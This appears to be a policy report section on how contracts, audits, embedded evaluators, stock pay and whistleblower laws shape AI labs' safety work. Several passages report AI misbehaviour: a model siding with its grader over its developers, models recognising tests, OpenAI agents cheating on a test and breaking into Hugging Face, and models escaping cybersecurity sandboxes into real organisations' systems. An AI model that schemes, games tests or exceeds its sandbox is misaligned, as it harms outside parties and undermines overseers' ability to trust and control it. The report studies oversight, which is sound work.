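The European Union's AI Act places duties on both labs and deploying firms. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must tell the firms that build on it what the model can and cannot do. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this report does, to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A firm that builds a lab's model into a product and sells it under its own name is normally the provider of that product. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider must manage the product's risks, and the deployer must follow the instructions and supervise its use.

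The Act covers labs as well as the firms below them, so it is closer to the paired rules in Laufer and colleagues' model than to the rule that backfires. But many of the duties it imposes concern documents and procedures, while the model's rules set a level of safety that everyone can measure. A lab could supply all the required information and still leave most of the safety work to its customers.

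Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint safety board to review new models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then acknowledged that small tests of its Bing search engine had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

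Kokotajlo's account was therefore right on the main point, although Microsoft's admission does not show that the tests harmed anyone. A joint board can review only the tests it knows about, and Microsoft could run these on its own search engine. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, so OpenAI could not easily have punished the breach by cutting Microsoft off.

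## Inspecting safety work: audits, embedded evaluators and hired testers

Unlike Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, an auditor can look for problems that nobody has reported to him, though he will miss some. We can use the earlier examples, in which an investor paid for safety work she could not see, to show how much an imperfect audit is worth to her.

### How much an imperfect audit saves

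In the one-link example, safety work costs the lab 10 and raises the chance of a harm-free year from 95% to 99%. The investor has to pay 247.5 on average to get it done. Suppose she also hires an honest auditor who detects skipped work with probability q and never accuses a lab that did the work. She pays the bonus b only if no harm occurs and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

A lab that does the work still expects pH·b − c. A lab that skips it has to avoid both harm and detection to collect the bonus, so it expects pL·(1 − q)·b. The smallest bonus that gets the work done is therefore

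b = c/(pH − pL·(1 − q)).

If the auditor catches skipped work half the time, the bonus is 10/0.515, or about 19.4, and the lab's expected pay is about 19.2. In the two-link example, if the auditor checks the deploying firm and both the investor and the lab can base their payments on what he finds, the investor's expected payment is c·(pH/(pH − pL·(1 − q)))², or about 37.

| Chance that the auditor catches skipped work | Expected pay, one link | Expected pay, two links |
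|---|---|---|
| No audit | 247.5 | 6,126 |
| 5% | 113 | 1,280 |
| 50% | 19 | 37 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Even an auditor who catches skipped work only one time in 20 cuts the one-link price by more than half. A careless lab collects its bonus 95% of the time without an audit, only four percentage points less often than a careful one. The auditor lowers the careless lab's rate to about 90%, which more than doubles the gap.

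Audits also make safety work worth buying in more cases. If the investor can hire the 50% auditor for 5, she will pay for the work whenever a harmful year would cost her more than about 606. Without him, the threshold is 6,187.5.

### Mistakes, faked evidence and advance notice

These savings shrink if the auditor sometimes accuses a careful lab, because the lab will want a larger bonus to make up for the years when it loses one unfairly. If the 50% auditor wrongly accuses careful labs 10% of the time, expected pay rises from 19.2 to 21.4, still far below the 247.5 needed without an audit. False accusations do more harm when the audit is weak. An auditor who accuses careful and careless labs equally often, say 5% of the time, is useless, and expected pay returns to 247.5.

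AI testing is prone to such mistakes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, thinks it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

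Faked evidence weakens the audit more. Suppose a lab can skip the safety work and spend 4 on records that always fool the auditor. Cheating then saves the lab 6, and the investor has to raise expected pay to 148.5 to prevent it. The 50% audit keeps its full value only if faking the records costs at least 9.2, almost as much as the work itself.

A lab that knows the test questions can also fake good results by training its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried out one remedy. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions Google could not see, and without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The two sides approved the software in advance and ran it in an encrypted part of Google's cloud. The method still required some trust in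 Google, because AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's own services helped confirm which code was running. Nobody published a safety score for the model.

The investor can announce how often she will audit, but not when, because advance notice helps a lab that would rather do safety work only when watched. If the 50% auditor comes in one year out of ten and the lab cannot predict which, the investor expects to pay 113 a year for safety work every year. If she announces the year, the audit has no effect in the other nine, and safety work every year costs her about 225 a year on average.

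Tests just before a model's release are inspections with advance notice. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, expects that signs of a model covertly working against its developers may appear partway through training and disappear from view before the final version. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the training data and how developers responded to warning signs. It has some evidence that behaviour changes during training. In one scenario, a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training sided with its grader over its developers' preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Because the unwanted behaviour was more common in the later version, this result does not show that such behaviour disappears.

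The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. Rost compares six existing ways of overseeing AI and suggests that disclosure works well for simple systems, such as tools that predict reoffending, but much less well for the most capable models. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, since the comparison relies on one person's ratings.

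### How often to inspect

An audit every year may cost more than it saves. If the 50% auditor charges 100 per visit and comes every year, the investor pays about 119 in total, including the lab's pay. Sending him at random in about 37% of years lowers her total to about 83, of which 37 goes to audits and 46 to the lab.

Fallah and Jordan (2023) analyse this choice in general in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*. In their model, a principal pays an agent a share of what its work earns and sometimes sends an inspector, who can tell only whether the agent followed safety rules. An agent that ignores the rules saves the cost of following them but causes a disaster with some probability. It gets nothing if there is a disaster or an inspector catches it.

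When disasters are rare enough, pay alone cannot make the agent follow the rules. Suppose its work earns 100, the rules cost it 10, and ignoring them leads to disaster 4% of the time. Even an agent that kept the whole 100 would save 10 by ignoring the rules and lose only 4 on average. With inspections, the principal can choose between paying generously and inspecting often. She has to inspect about 17% of the time if the agent keeps half of the earnings, and about 31% of the time if it keeps 30%.

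Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more. When safety becomes more expensive, the principal also pays more but may inspect more or less often, because the higher pay gives the agent more to lose.

A principal with several agents and few inspectors may concentrate on the agents that are cheapest to inspect. In a numerical example by Fallah and Jordan, where agents differed only in the cost of inspecting them, the principal did not inspect a substantial share of the expensive ones. Agents therefore gain by making themselves hard to inspect, and a lab could do this by restricting access or insisting on lengthy legal agreements. Fallah and Jordan did not test their theory on data from real inspections.

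These models assume that the principal will carry out the inspections she promises, but she can save money by cancelling them. If the lab believes the promise of random visits, it does the work and the auditor never finds anything, so cancelling his visits would save the investor 37 a year. Even if she were certain that the lab had skipped the work, a visit would cost 100 and give her only a 50% chance of saving a bonus of about 46. A lab that understands this will expect no visits and skip the work. She can make the promise credible by paying the auditor in advance, or a law can require the visits.

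*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that an investor who can make binding promises has no best contract. Suppose she pays the lab only if the auditor visits and finds nothing wrong, and no harm occurs. With a 1% chance of a visit, a payment of about 1,942 is enough, and the visits cost her 1 a year on average. With a 0.1% chance, the payment is about 19,417 and the visits cost 0.1. She can always save a little more by making visits rarer and the payment larger, but no lab would rely on such an unlikely payment to fund its safety work.

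Garbuz and colleagues prove that this problem is solved if either the principal cannot commit to a particular chance of inspection or she may never pay more after an inspection than without one. Under the second restriction, the investor's best plan is again to send the auditor in about 37% of years.

### Checking cheaply first

Another way to save money is to run a cheap check first and then decide whether to pay for a thorough one. Suppose a lab hires an outside tester to search a new model for dangerous behaviour. A careful search costs the tester 10 more than a superficial one, and it finds a serious flaw 40% of the time, while a superficial search finds one 20% of the time. The lab can pay 15 to review the tester's records and learn how careful the search was.

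The lab could pay 50 for every flaw found, which would cost it 20 on average. It could review every search and pay 10 for each careful one, which would cost 25. Its cheapest plan is to review only the searches that find a flaw, and to pay 25 if the review shows that the search was careful. That costs 10 in pay and 6 in reviews on average, or 16 in total. But a careful tester who finds nothing earns nothing under this plan, so the tester has to be able to wait for a success.

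In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study contracts of this kind for customers who worry that an AI provider is secretly using a cheaper model. They show that a computer can find the best contract quickly if the provider has only a few models to choose from, or if the two checks are independent and the customer wants the best model. In the second case, the customer needs to pay for only one combination of results, as in the tester example. In general, however, even finding a contract close to the best one is computationally intractable.

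They also show that the cost of inspection can use up the entire benefit of good work. Suppose good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. If the cheap check reveals nothing and the thorough check costs 1, the customer gains nothing by buying good work.

In tests on question-answering and code-generation data, customers got better results from contracts that let them choose when to inspect than from contracts that didn't. These tests support using the method to buy text and code, where customers can sample many answers. Safety work produces fewer results to sample, and a lab may find it easy to pass a low-effort check that it can predict.

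### Who pays and chooses the inspector

So far the auditor has been honest, but a lab could pay him to keep quiet, just as the deploying firm could pay a supervisor. A lab caught by the 50% auditor would offer him at most about 18, the value of its bonus after allowing for the chance of harm. The investor can outbid the lab by promising him 20 for each failure he proves. If the lab then does the work, there are no failures to prove, so the promise costs her nothing. But the promise also gives him a reason to invent failures, so somebody has to check his evidence too.

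A lab that chooses its own auditor rarely needs to bribe him for a favorable report, because he knows that a harsh one could lose him future business. Evaluators employed by the lab depend on it for their salaries and may also hold its stock. An insurer that would have to pay for harm the lab caused has a better reason to inspect its safety work carefully.

MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that labs could pool money for audits, or that "auditees can pay but not select". There is good evidence for this approach from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the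 factories cut their pollution. A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a search for dangerous behaviour, so the gains might be smaller for AI.

Some evaluators try to protect their independence by limiting what they accept from AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment for reviewing labs, although companies have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR reports raising commitments of about $71 million from February to August 2026. With this funding, it does not need fees, but it still depends on the labs for access.

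Accenture, a consulting company, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which chose it in September 2026 as the first embedded evaluator to work inside the lab. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

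Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that, by Anthropic's standard, an evaluator should hold no equity in the lab and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard because it is big enough to survive the loss of one client, but it would still lose business if its reports damaged its partnership with Anthropic.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

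An auditor's right to publish matters as much as his ability to find problems, because his findings help the investor only if they reach her. If the 50% auditor works for a lab that can block nine out of ten of his unfavourable findings, he helps her no more than the 5% auditor would, and expected pay is 113 instead of 19.

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic's evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters also cites a person familiar with earlier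 reviews who said such secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

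Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic has only promised not to remove its evaluators, whereas a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

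OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
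| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

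Both accounts conclude that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. They are right, because an employee would not ordinarily need approval to talk to colleagues. thezvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Some of the terms still protect the assessors. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm.

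Employees may still be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

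Outside reviewers sometimes publish unfavourable findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report about AI that automates research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

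Reviewers may also soften their reports to keep their access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Researchers from METR and Redwood investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, and received more complete records only on the last visit. Reuters reports that the researchers stood by their findings, but that concern about deterring labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced what they wrote and removed.

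The investigation also had limits that better publishing rights would not have removed. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers' judgment.

### When a hired tester's work causes the harm

Inspection itself can be dangerous. In 2026, models from Meta and Google broke into other companies' systems during tests the labs had delegated to Irregular, a contractor, which harmed people outside the arrangement.

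Responsibility in such a case is hard to divide because both sides have safety work to do. The contractor has to keep the test separate from real systems and stop it if something goes wrong. The lab has to decide whether its model is safe to test this way and whether the contractor's precautions are good enough. Each can see only part of the other's work. A break-in could result from carelessness by either, and each can say it relied on the other.

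A contract between the lab and the contractor can settle which of them pays for damage, but it can also weaken the other's incentives. If the contractor is liable for all the damage, the lab has little reason to check its precautions, and a small contractor may be unable to pay for serious damage. The contractor has less reason to be careful if the lab is liable for everything. A sensible contract makes the contractor responsible for the test environment, and the lab responsible for checking it before handing over a model and for any damage the contractor cannot afford. The companies that suffered the break-ins did not agree to the contract, so it should not limit what they can claim.

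The lab and its contractor also both want to keep an incident quiet. The contractor wants more work from AI companies, and the lab doesn't want to publicise what its model did. An outside evaluator who reports only to the lab would not solve this problem. Requiring both to notify the victims and an outside body would help, because either could then get into trouble if the other reported first.

A contractor that works for several labs, as Irregular did, brings experience from one to the next but can repeat the same mistake at each. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating.

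### What outsiders can check for themselves

Most people who depend on a lab's safety work will never see inside the lab. They have to rely on its public promises, and a promise is of little use to them if they cannot tell whether the lab has kept it.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, called Superalignment, over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Outsiders could not check the promise because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured or how much the team was using. They also could not tell whether a small share in the first year meant OpenAI was breaking its promise or planned to catch up later.

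The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The public learned this from people who had left or spoke anonymously, not from any check on the promise.

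Computing power is easier to measure than most safety effort, because data centres record its use. OpenAI could have promised a certain number of chip-hours each year and asked an auditor to confirm them. The auditor would also have needed a definition of safety research, since a lab could relabel other work. Even an exact count would not have measured the quality of the research.

Labs now put many of their promises into safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will handle the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion,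 depending on how fully it addressed that criterion. One researcher scored each part, and two others reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so labs could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

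These scores measure what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them. A careful lab that publishes little can therefore score worse than a careless one that promises a lot. The criteria also do not cover the quality of a promised process, so a company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold that is much too high.

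Rankings also depend on what the scorers look at. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave them 5% and 20%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are out of date for Anthropic because they apply to the policy it replaced in February 2026.

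Outside audits could show whether companies keep the promises in these documents. Signatories of the White House Accord promised such audits, but Reuters notes that the one-page document did not specify how they should work. A signatory can therefore choose a friendly evaluator, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept its word. OpenAI says its four November assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the accord's loose terms make that claim hard to dispute.

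Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. As MINT Research explains, from 1 January 2028 frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary. The audits are predictable, and a lab cannot cancel them when they become inconvenient. But because the developer commissions the audit, it may still be able to choose an auditor who wants to be hired again.

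The results will also depend on how clearly each lab's obligations are worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A lab audited against such a promise can pass by showing that it met to discuss a pause and decided against one.

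## How stock, bonuses and pledges shape decisions inside labs

The people inside a lab who decide whether a model is ready usually own shares in it, though the lab can bar outside evaluators from doing so. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million from Anthropic for 2025, largely in stock and options, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, received $16.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Labs also pay much of their research staff partly in stock, which normally vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages over several years.

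Stock gives an employee a reason to prevent accidents that would lower the share price. If she owns $2 million of stock and a data leak cuts the price by 30%, she loses $600,000. But stock does little to reward careful testing, and it can give her a strong reason to dislike test results that cause delays. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, she owns one part in 750,000 of it, so she would gain about $133 from an extra week of careful testing that saved shareholders $100 million. If the same testing led to a delay that lowered the price by 5%, she would lose $100,000.

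A cash bonus for launching on time is worse than stock, because it rewards speed whatever happens to the share price later. It also draws effort away from unmeasured safety work, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model.

### Selling before the harm appears

When an employee can sell her shares matters as much as how many she owns. Suppose a manager can test a model for two more months or release it now. If she tests it, each of her shares will be worth $100 both six months and two years from now. If she skips the tests, early revenue will raise the price to $104 at six months, but there is a 10% chance that a serious flaw will come to light between then and the two-year mark. Investors who buy her shares do not know that she skipped the tests.

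| Manager's choice | Average price if she sells at six months | Average price if she sells at two years |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | $100 | $100 |
| Skip them, when a flaw would drive away customers and lower the price by $60 | $104 | $98 |
| Skip them, when a flaw would mostly hurt strangers and lower the price by $30 | $104 | $101 |

If the flaw would drive away customers, she runs the tests only if she has to wait to sell her shares. To make her run them, the company would have to stop her from selling more than a third of her shares before the second date. If the flaw would mostly hurt strangers, she does better by skipping the tests whichever date she sells on, so making her wait longer does not help.

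Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the public offering and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. If the manager in the example could sell 45% of her shares early, she would still gain by skipping the tests, because she would make $4 on each share she sold early and lose an average of $2 on each of the rest. Real employees have more reason to look ahead than she does, because many have unvested stock and expect to receive more.

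After those two opportunities, most of Anthropic's staff must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. Anthropic adopted the rule to prevent insider trading and let executives share sensitive information with staff. The rule also stops an employee who learns of a dangerous flaw from selling right away, but if the flaw takes years to cause harm, the employee could still sell before the public finds out.

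The founders have to wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they cannot sell most of their shares until the company publishes its third-quarter 2027 results or 365 days pass after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They can transfer up to 29% about halfway through this period. These restrictions protect new shareholders from many shares being sold at once, and none depends on how safe Anthropic's models turn out to be.

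### What bankers' pay can teach AI labs

Regulators faced a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2008, when loans that had earned bankers large bonuses went bad. One remedy is deferral, which holds back part of a manager's pay for several years. Another is a clawback, which lets the company take back money it has already paid. A third is debt-like pay, such as a company pension that the manager may lose if the company fails.

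Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, argued that tying bankers' pay more closely to shareholders' returns would not solve the problem. Banks lend mostly borrowed money, which makes their shareholders favour gambles, as debt did at the small lab. Bebchuk and Spamann proposed linking pay to a mix of the bank's common shares, preferred shares and bonds, so that bankers would also lose money when the bank's lenders did.

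*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) compares debt-like pay with a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy. If a manager expects her company to fail whatever she does, the bonus no longer motivates her, but debt-like pay still gives her a reason to preserve what she can, because its value depends on how much is left for lenders. Edmans and Liu also found that managers should usually hold proportionally more of the company's shares than of its debt, since shares reward effort more.

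The earlier example of the small lab shows why debt-like pay might have to be larger in AI. When the lab owed lenders 50, its cautious plan left shareholders 10 and lenders 50, while its fast plan left shareholders 27 and lenders 45 on average. A manager with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt would get 0.60 from the cautious plan and 0.72 from the fast one, so she would still choose the fast plan. To prefer the cautious plan, she would need more than 3.4% of the debt for each 1% of the shares. Holding equal proportions of both makes her count the lenders' losses, but neither shares nor debt reflects the much larger harm to outsiders.

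Evidence from banks gives these remedies some support. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and their counterparts at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They did not lose this money when the banks collapsed. However, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that bank chief executives generally did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily on them. Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to shareholders' did no better in the crisis and may have done worse. Many of these executives probably misjudged the danger, and deferring pay does not correct that kind of mistake.

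Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay before the crisis had a lower risk of default and performed better during it. This is a correlation, and cautious banks may have chosen cautious forms of pay. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) have stronger evidence because they studied a British rule that made banks defer more pay. Banks covered by the rule became less risky relative to other companies, though more of their chief executives left voluntarily.

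Deferring a bonus can also weaken the effort that the delay is supposed to improve. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had Indian loan officers assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Rewards for good lending decisions made the officers examine applications more carefully, but the effect was weaker when the reward was deferred by three months. A safety tester might respond the same way to a bonus due in five years.

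No frontier lab has publicly announced that it will hold back or recover pay if one of its models causes harm. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing subjects it to a clawback rule, but the rule covers only executives' bonuses based on financial results that the company later has to correct. An executive who released a dangerous model could keep her bonus if the accounts were accurate. A lab could adopt a broader rule by contract, but it would have to define the harm and decide who was responsible.

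### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A lab could stop giving evaluators stock instead of delaying it. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that staff who decide whether a model is safe to release may lose large sums if they decide it isn't. If the employee with $2 million of stock had been paid in cash, she would not lose $100,000 by recommending a delay.

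The main objection in the essay is that stock can make a warning more credible, because managers may take an evaluator more seriously if she loses money by speaking up. The essay's answer is that a lab should decide in advance how it will respond to evidence, and do so whatever the warning cost the person who gave it. The person who raised the objection agreed but doubted that labs would behave so well, and still favoured cash. Stock also discourages some evaluators from warning managers at all, so managers learn less when they hear no warning.

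Other readers worried about the cost. One estimated that mid-level researchers at large labs earned $800,000–900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in stock, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost about $600 million more a year. But few researchers evaluate risks. Replacing the stock of 50 evaluators with cash would cost about $30 million a year at the same rate, and a lab could sell new shares to pay for it. Anthropic could easily afford this after its public offering.

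Recruitment is a more serious problem, because able people may prefer jobs that come with stock in a growing company. Anthropic's offering price was about 41% above its latest private price, so an evaluator who had taken $600,000 in cash instead of stock at that private price would have missed a gain of about $250,000. A lab could compensate with a higher salary, but it would have to guess how fast the shares would rise.

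A lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. One commenter wanted all technical and policy staff to give up stock that pays out with profits, so that more people could judge the risks without a financial stake. That rule would be expensive and could drive away staff who want to share in the company's success. A narrower rule would cost less but make it harder for people to move between evaluation and other work. It would also leave out the chief executive, who would still hold stock and might overrule the evaluators.

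In reply, some readers proposed other rewards. "Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI safely brought large benefits to the world, but somebody would have to judge whether it had. Another reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until they turned out to be right, then giving them a large prize. That would exclude people who need a salary, and those who took the job anyway might be short of money and easier to pressure.

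According to the essay, safety staff at the time appeared to receive stock like their colleagues, and job listings from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also suggested this. By contrast, Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, own no shares and are paid only for their time and service.

Paying a small group of senior evaluators in cash seems worth trying, because it removes an obvious conflict of interest at modest cost. But nobody has tested whether it would make them more willing to recommend a delay, and they could still fear losing their jobs.

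### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company that can take back employees' stock can use that power to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Piper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that departing employees who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces a clause requiring a departing employee to keep the terms confidential "now and forever".

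The threat covered stock that staff had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's tests in India, refused to sign the agreement even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people would find that hard, and outsiders cannot tell how many former employees kept quiet because of the agreements.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then published documents that made this harder to believe. One letter, signed by a senior executive, required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Altman himself had signed papers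 that gave the company broad power over employees' equity.

A threat to take away stock can silence people even if no one carries it out. OpenAI had no need to act against leavers who signed and kept quiet, so Altman may well be right that nobody lost any stock.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. At first, outsiders could not confirm that everyone had received this message, because anyone still bound by the old terms could not say so. The change matters because the public relies on former staff for information, such as details of the Superalignment team's computing power.

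### Legal protection for staff who speak up

A lab can endanger people without breaking any law, so protections for workers who report crimes may not cover an employee who reports a risky model. In May 2025 US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill this gap. The bill would protect current and former staff who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would also cover independent contractors, and a worker would only need to have acted in good faith to be protected (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

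The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, also wants Congress to pass it, ideally with stronger terms. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no progress on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee.

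California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects only employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but the law does not cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Federal law also protects staff at a listed company such as Anthropic who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include knowingly false statements about safety.

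These laws can help a worker who loses her job for speaking up, though she may wait a long time for compensation. They do not compensate her if her report lowers the value of her own stock.

### Giving the stock away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity, which may leave them with less to gain from releasing a model early. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the combined pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. However, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as not legally binding, and that the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom.

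If the founders carry out their pledges, they will keep 20 cents of every dollar that their shares gain. Suppose a safety delay lowered the share price to 10% below the offering price. The founders' shares would lose about $14 billion, with about $2.8 billion coming out of what they planned to keep and $11.2 billion out of their gifts. The pledge would therefore make the delay much cheaper for a founder who cared only about her own money, but not for one who valued the gifts just as much.

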